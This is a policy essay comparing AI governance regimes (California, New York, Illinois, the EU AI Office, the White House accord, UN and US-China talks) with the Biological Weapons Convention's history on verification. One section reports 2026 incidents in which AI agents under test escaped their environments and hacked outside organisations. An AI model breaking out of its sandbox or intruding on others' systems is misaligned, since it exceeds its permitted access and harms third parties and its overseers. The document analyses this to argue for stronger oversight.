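Many large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Companies began writing these voluntarily, but since January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish and follow one. A company counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

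But California doesn't routinely check whether companies follow their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the campaign group ARI, objects that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

New York and Illinois have each tried to fill part of this gap with laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours and gives the work to a new state office. A research centre at Binghamton University will independently test advanced systems and help the office review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits.

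The European Union has come closest to inspection. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the European Commission's AI Office can use in turn on developers of general-purpose models. It can first demand documents. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order changes or, in the most extreme case, make the company withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

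No official under the Biological Weapons Convention has anything like the second power. However, the AI Office is short of staff for this work. Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 people by 2030. In November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers wrote to European leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

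The American federal government relies on cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. Under the version that officials reviewed with four companies in August, a developer may submit a model up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). The September accord relies more on the companies themselves. Its signatories promised internal controls, a team to make sure these work, and an external audit, among other measures, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

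On 3 December the White House and the companies set dates for these steps. Each company agreed to form its team and hire its auditor by the end of the month. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Strand | Legal force | Who checks |
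|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Voluntary at first; California now makes large developers publish and follow theirs | Mainly the company |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Binding, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, which can evaluate a model itself |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | The emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue |
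| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | A new state office, with help from a university centre |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from the start of 2027 | Independent auditors |
| National AI security institutes | Companies in Britain and the United States cooperate voluntarily | The institutes' own testers |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | A promise by Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, on terms the company accepts |
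| Chip export controls | Binding on exporters | Licensing and customs officials |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A company team, an auditor the company hires, and its board |

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see much more than an institute that receives a model shortly before release, but they would still work there at the company's invitation.

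### What five layers can stop

Suppose that someone who wants to misuse a model has to get past five layers of prevention: the developer's safeguards, an outside evaluation, monitoring of customers, limits on access to chips, and defences such as police work and DNA screening. If each layer independently stops, say, 30% of attempts, the chance of getting past all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so together they stop about 83%.

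If the developer releases the weights, only the last two layers still work, and together they stop 51% of attempts (1 − 0.7^2). The table shows what happens if a fifth of the people making attempts escape every layer, perhaps because they live in a country that has none. It also shows what an extra layer of the same quality would add.

| Layers in place | Attempts stopped if nobody escapes | Attempts stopped if a fifth escape every layer |
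|---|---|---|
| Five | 83% | 67% |
| Six | 88% | 71% |
| Two, after the weights are out | 51% | 41% |
| Three, after the weights are out | 66% | 53% |

If a fifth of attempts escape every layer, no number of layers can stop more than 80%. Adding a sixth layer raises the share stopped from 67% to 71%, while extending the existing five to the people who escape them raises it to 83%. Governments would therefore gain more by closing this shared gap than by adding another rule for companies that already follow several. Once the model's weights are out, though, adding a working layer helps slightly more, raising the share stopped from 41% to 53%, compared with 51% for closing the gap. That makes DNA screening and similar measures unusually valuable, because they still work when someone has a private copy of the model.

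The example leaves out repeated attempts. Someone who can try five times, with the same 17% chance each time, has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The example also treats all attempts as equally dangerous, but those who get past every layer may include governments with far more skill and money than anyone the layers stop. Real layers are also not fully independent, since a mistake in one company's test results could mislead an auditor, a state office and the AI Office at once.

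The example also assumes that the danger comes from a person misusing a model, but in the summer of 2026 the trouble began inside the developers' own laboratories.

### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026?

AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. In several security tests in 2026, agents left the environment their developers had set up and broke into other organisations' computers.

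In the best-known case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and shut down an intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations' systems during tests. It had found these cases in its own review. The earliest dated from April, so the public learned of it at least three months after it happened. On 31 July a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*).

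Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, checked OpenAI's account and published their own reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. This was better than relying on the company's word alone, but no California rule had required OpenAI to disclose the attack, let alone to give investigators access.

At a California state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official in the governor's emergency office, told legislators that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some kinds of deception by a model against its developer, but not every break-in at another company. Even a report would not necessarily have informed the public, because the law exempts such reports from California's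 public records rules (statute published by Counsel Stack).

New York's shorter deadline would probably have made little difference. The 72 hours begin when a developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that a critical incident has happened, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If a company doesn't notice an incident for three months, the 72 hours don't begin until then. New York has also aligned some of its key definitions with California's, so the same incident might not count in New York.

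OpenAI, which had earlier opposed Californian legislation on AI safety, has since proposed a more useful change. It wants the state to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for incidents that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such a rule would make developers look for these incidents, rather than only telling them when to report the ones they happen to find.

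The July incidents are not a fair test of the EU's enforcement, since its powers began only on 2 August. Its later actions are more informative. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

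The Office is the regulator with the strongest powers, but three months after those powers began, it still lacked an overall picture of the incidents, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. She told journalists that the Office had received the companies' incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said information requests were the usual first step and investigations could follow.

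Just as governments run most of the web for biology, developers run much of the web for AI. They write the frameworks, hire the auditors and file the incident reports. Suppose that three of the five layers in the invented example depend on the developer noticing a problem. A problem the developer misses gets past all three, and the remaining two stop only 51%, the same as if the weights had been released.

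More outside evaluators would help, but tests could then go wrong in more places. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen listed independent evaluators, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among the organisations that had lost control of agents.

### The case for many centres

Defenders of polycentric governance can point out that some of these bodies acted faster than the Convention's Working Group. The AI Office sent its questions three weeks after it gained the power to demand answers, and the companies agreed on dates for hiring auditors about two months after they signed the accord. But the accord was quick partly because it is short and nobody can enforce it. European legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, but the AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years later.

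Separate jurisdictions can also try different rules and compare the results. California requires incident reports within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, while Illinois requires audits. In a few years, officials may be able to see whether shorter deadlines produce better reports or just less detailed ones, and whether auditors find problems that companies missed. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

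This comparison works only if officials can see one another's evidence, and much of it is confidential. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange safety reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing reports would also help states spot a pattern across incidents that each might consider minor. The platform would still leave out the AI Office and other foreign regulators without a separate arrangement.

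The best argument for the web is probably that no single refusal can end the whole effort, the way the American refusal ended work on the protocol in 2001. Pho recounts that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, before signing the narrower SB 53. His veto didn't prevent New York from adopting a shorter deadline or Illinois from requiring audits. When the White House chose an accord based on what Trump called "self-policing", the states' laws and the EU's powers remained in force.

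However, even if the American part of the web rests on many small decisions, Congress could replace the state laws with a single national standard. Companies would have one set of duties instead of several overlapping ones, and a strong standard could cover developers in every state. But a weak one could remove New York's deadline and Illinois's audits. ARI's objection to SB 53 addresses this risk, since a national law modelled on SB 53 would extend its lack of verification to the whole country.

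### The case against

The first objection is that separate regimes can have the same gap. California's definition of an incident left out the OpenAI hack, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out and affected the European market, as in the Hugging Face case. A court might agree, but for now the law is least clear about testing, when developers run some of their riskiest experiments.

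Thresholds create another gap. The EU's strictest duties apply from 10^25 operations, while the California and New York laws begin above 10^26. A model between the two could face those duties in the EU but fall outside both state laws. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue also avoid the heavier duties in those states, even if they release the weights of a very capable model.

A defender of the web of prevention could reply that legislators can fix one law without reopening a treaty, and that even a regulated company may ask for a fix, as OpenAI's proposal shows. This reply is fair for agent incidents, where a developer can stop a test and change its methods, but much weaker for model weights that are already public.

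The second objection is that companies may loosen voluntary terms under competitive pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

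A reasonable argument for this change is that if one company stops while a less careful rival carries on, the rival may reach a dangerous ability first, in which case the pause will have made nobody safer. But the same reasoning makes a company's pledge least reliable in a close race, when the pressure to skip precautions is strongest. A rule that bound all the competitors would remove the excuse that a rival might carry on.

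State law only partly solves this problem. New York will be able to penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework. It must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so the public would at least find out. The maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, which is at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company the heavier duties cover, and far less for the biggest.

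The EU has a stronger remedy. If a company in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The company could not then drop them just because a rival was catching up, though it could still stop selling the model in Europe.

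## What does the Convention's history predict for an AI agency?

A company that finds European rules too strict can leave the European market, and no regulator in Brussels or California can inspect another government's own AI work. Only an agreement between governments could fill those gaps. The Convention's history supports some predictions about such an agreement, but each holds only if the cause that operated in biology also operates in AI.

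### Predictions and their causes

If governments leave verification out of an AI treaty to finish it quickly, they will probably struggle to add it later. Once the treaty takes effect, a government that doesn't want inspectors already has what it wants, and the others have little left to offer in exchange for its consent. This obstacle isn't specific to biology, so it applies to AI too. The nuclear inspectorate did gain wider powers after its failure in Iraq, but it already had inspectors, an organisation and a budget.

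A treaty that starts with verification can also lose it. Wasil and colleagues describe the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The first let each country post inspectors around the clock at certain sites, where they could search any vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Russia halted the visits in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but each had lost much of its ability to check whether the other did.

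The country with the most advanced AI will probably object to inspection to protect its secrets. In 2001 the United States had the largest known biodefence programme and thought it had the most to lose from visits. It also leads in AI, and its companies' model weights are worth far more to a thief than the layout of a vaccine plant. Wasil and colleagues cite the 2001 American refusal as an example of concern for proprietary information, although Mahley's main complaint was that inspectors would fail to catch cheats. AI negotiators should expect to hear both objections. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that governments will accept more openness if they see more danger, so the leading country's position could change.

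An AI agency with nothing to inspect would probably stay as small as the Convention's support unit, because its members would have little reason to pay for more. An agency with real powers would need engineers who can interpret tests of the newest models, but AI companies can pay them much more. Wasil and colleagues think these engineers may prefer an organisation with a positive mission to one that only polices others.

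An AI agency's founders would choose its voting rules. One government could block the agency, as one can under the Convention, only if they chose to require consensus. Diplomats often do, because consensus reassures powerful governments.

Insiders will probably expose much of the cheating. Defectors revealed the Soviet biological programme, and Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers with revealing Iran's nuclear work, although Iran was under inspection at the time. Detecting cheating on AI would depend only partly on insiders. Satellites can find a large data centre, and a hacked company may notice the attack, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. But neither would reveal what a government was training inside a data centre it had declared.

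A norm against misusing AI might restrain some governments, but less than the norm against biological weapons does. Hardly anyone defends spreading disease as a weapon, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI. A norm against particular uses is more plausible. Klyman and Piliero, for example, want the United States and China to promise to limit their use of AI in influence operations.

### The difference in motive

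The biggest difference between the two cases is that governments want AI more than they wanted biological weapons. In 1969 the United States gave up weapons that its planners thought had little use. Governments expect AI to strengthen their armed forces and their economies, so they would be giving up much more.

This makes the first prediction look too optimistic, because the Convention was easy to conclude partly because its sponsors thought they were giving up little. An AI treaty that restricted something valuable might be hard to conclude even without inspectors.

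However, a government that gives up something valuable has more reason to check that its rivals are doing the same. The United States renounced its biological weapons without asking for proof from other countries, but insisted on inspectors when it agreed to limit its nuclear missiles. Governments may therefore reach fewer agreements on AI than they did on biology, but want more verification in the ones they reach.

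### How little one treaty can prove

The predictions all come from one treaty, and it is easy to find causes for an outcome that is already known. Two of the three main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have inspectors, which would suggest, contrary to these predictions, that an AI treaty would probably have them too. Three cases are too few for that count to mean much, but predictions based on a single treaty have even less support.

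Recent diplomacy on AI is a partial check on these predictions, since it took place after the history they are based on. But it involves many of the same governments, and sometimes the same diplomats, so it isn't independent evidence. It also can't test what an AI agency would do, because none exists.

### The United Nations: advice without inspection

The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press text, the panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve independently of governments and companies. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and gave every government an equal seat.

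The panel had published its preliminary report a few days earlier. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI is clear. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the panel's two chairs, said there was no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

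None of this involves checking what anyone does, so it fits the pattern in which governments agree on changes that demand little of them. But governments have moved faster on such changes for AI than for biology. The parties to the Convention decided in 2022 to develop a scientific advisory body and still don't have one. One likely reason for the difference is that the UN General Assembly, which set up the AI dialogue, can decide by vote.

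In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) doubts that the panel can keep to its "strictly scientific, non-political mandate". Which risks matter most, and how countries should obtain computing power, are political questions. He also thinks that spreading AI quickly, as the panel recommends, could make poorer countries more dependent on the few companies that supply it.

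The consultations before the dialogue also resembled arguments over the Convention's Article X. EIN Presswire reports that organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. Developing countries would probably expect an AI agency to offer help as well as rules.

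### The United States and China: talks without checks

At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The next exchange was due by November. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the two governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

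In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, expects the planned US-China channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. That is a real obstacle, because governments can't share warnings they don't receive, and officials in California said the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold.

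On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Six days after Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

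The presidents met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In his reported remarks, he described no way for either country to check that the other was keeping this promise. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

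The United States and China quickly agreed on a promise that neither could easily verify, much as the superpowers did in 1971. The incident channel also resembles the Convention's confidence-building measures, because each government decides what to report. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks these limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both countries a reason to avoid limits.

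The talks are still worth taking seriously. A warning about an escaped AI agent could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, as long as it was true and prompt. The warning channel would be of little use against a government that wanted to hide something.

### How a majority failed to get a treaty on autonomous weapons

A clearer test of the consensus rule came in November 2026, at talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties must all agree. Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating a binding agreement.

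Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposal shrank during the week.

| Time | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, with the support of a clear majority |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
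| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate", by consensus, an instrument |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies also reported that the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate one. According to A News, a group of government experts will develop the instrument over two years and recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible. Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who also chairs the Convention's Working Group, was less optimistic and said that "diplomats are very slow," according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

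The consensus rule let Russia remove the word "negotiate", but Russia was not alone in opposing binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, says that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO countries were open to a new protocol, so some of this opposition may have been mild. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates had looked for a compromise while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks.

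A majority vote would probably have produced a mandate to negotiate, but the countries investing most in autonomous weapons could have refused to join the resulting treaty. The difference in motive therefore matters as much as the voting rule. The two superpowers wrote the ban on biological weapons themselves in 1971, but in 2026 they wouldn't commit to negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons.

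### Are AI companies different from drug companies?

AI company leaders have departed most clearly from the biological pattern. The American drug industry opposed the protocol, whereas Sam Altman named the IAEA as a precedent in 2023. According to Klyman and Piliero, he also suggested an agency like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear plants. In 2026 OpenAI asked California for stricter monitoring duties, and Dario Amodei offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.

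This is weak evidence against the prediction that industry will help to defeat inspection. These leaders have mostly called for national rules or made voluntary offers. The drug companies were reacting to a detailed draft that would have sent foreign officials into their plants, and no government has yet presented an AI company with such a draft.

### What follows for an inspectorate?

The most pessimistic conclusion is that AI will have no international inspectorate. The best argument for it is that inspection would need the consent of the United States, Russia and China. The United States and Russia have resisted inspectors in biology and binding rules on autonomous weapons, and all three countries value AI more than they valued biological weapons in 1972. Even a successful inspection might achieve little because, as Wasil points out, great powers can protect an accused country from punishment.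 But the American and Russian governments valued their missiles highly and still admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites, because each wanted to know what the other had.

Wasil and colleagues think any AI agreement will probably need effective verification, because AI could give a country a large strategic advantage. That claim is too strong for agreements in general, since the Convention has 189 parties and no verification. It is much more convincing for an agreement that requires governments to give up something they want.

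If they are right, engineers should build and test methods of inspection before diplomats start negotiating. A government that called verification impossible would then have to explain what was wrong with a working system. In 1968, when British diplomats called it impossible, nobody had a working system to show them. But the protocol's history suggests a limit to this strategy. In 1993 the VEREX experts found that some combinations of measures would help, yet the United States rejected inspection eight years later. Dangerous open-weight models may also appear while engineers are still building and testing.

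Relying on a web of separate rules avoids much of the delay. Klyman and Piliero point to the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited risky behaviour, such as sailing too close together, rather than ships, and required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. They suggest that governments could notify one another of AI incidents or the start of a large training run. Rivals can also share safety technology. The United States gave the Soviet Union technology for locking nuclear weapons with codes, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

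The best argument for this approach is that governments can adopt each rule separately and rules about behaviour last longer as technology changes. However, a government training a model in secret would not give notice of it, so this approach has the same weakness against determined states as the web of prevention in biology.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more hopeful precedent because it shows that governments can agree to inspect a dual-use industry in private hands. But its negotiators had the industry's support, recent attacks to point to and unusually good relations between the great powers. Governing AI has some support from industry, but relations between the great powers are now much worse. As Wasil notes, there has also been no event like the atomic bombings to make AI's dangers obvious.

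The evidence best supports the pessimistic forecast for the next few years. The chemical precedent suggests that the outlook could change quickly if a serious accident frightened the great powers at a time when they could work together. Such periods can be short, which is a good reason to develop and test an inspection system now, even if nobody is ready to negotiate.

### Design choices and what they cost

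Majority voting would prevent one government from blocking an AI agency's decisions. Most decisions of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council need a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes if everyone takes part. The rule for challenge inspections is better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote to stop it within 12 hours. Any 11 members can therefore ensure that an inspection happens by refusing to vote against it.

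A powerful government may stay out of an AI agency that could outvote it. A voting rule also can't make governments use their rights. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, have the right to request challenge inspections, but none has ever taken place.

A small founding group would reach agreement more easily. Suppose each government has a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. All 189 parties to the Convention would then agree only about 15% of the time (0.99^189), compared with 82% for twenty governments and 98% for two. Real objections come mostly from a few powerful countries, which any useful founding group would have to include, so the true gain would be smaller.

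Wasil and colleagues note that agreements between two countries avoid this gridlock but can collapse when relations worsen, as New START's inspections did. A small group would also write rules for countries that had no say in them, and those countries might then host the data centres that members had banned. The founders could offer them seats, or access to useful AI in return for joining. But that would probably revive the argument over Articles III and X about which technology is safe to share.

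Governments can also avoid a group that requires consensus by negotiating a treaty elsewhere. Antena 3 gives the 2008 ban on cluster munitions as an example. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to control what those countries do.

Review clauses would let the agency change its rules without a new treaty. The Convention's parties review it about every five years, but open-weight AI models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. An AI treaty could let a technical committee revise the compute threshold every few months, with each change taking effect unless a large majority objected. Governments would have to accept limits they couldn't foresee, and the US Senate might refuse to approve such a treaty. The committee could also weaken the rules as easily as strengthen them.

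A clause could make the whole treaty expire unless the parties added verification by a fixed date. This would pressure governments that were happy with an unverified ban, but it would also let one of them end the ban by stalling until the deadline.

Inspections that protect secrets would answer part of Mahley's objection. The agency could rerun samples of a company's work under joint control without removing the model weights. Wasil and colleagues also mention hardware that would automatically alert an international authority if it detected unauthorised code. But the more a system conceals from inspectors, the more opportunities it leaves to cheat. China would also have reason to distrust monitoring devices built into American-designed chips, so both sides would need to examine the equipment, which takes time and money.

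Protecting whistleblowers would help the agency learn what satellites and chip counts can't show. Members could let employees report directly to the agency, forbid companies from punishing them, and offer asylum to those in danger. The agency should also accept evidence from defectors, which Russia wanted to exclude under the protocol.

Whistleblower protections would be weakest in the countries with the most to hide, because a secretive government could still treat an informant as a spy. Some reports would be false, and others would reveal trade secrets unrelated to any violation. The agency would need inspectors to check which reports were true, so these protections would supplement inspections more than replace them.
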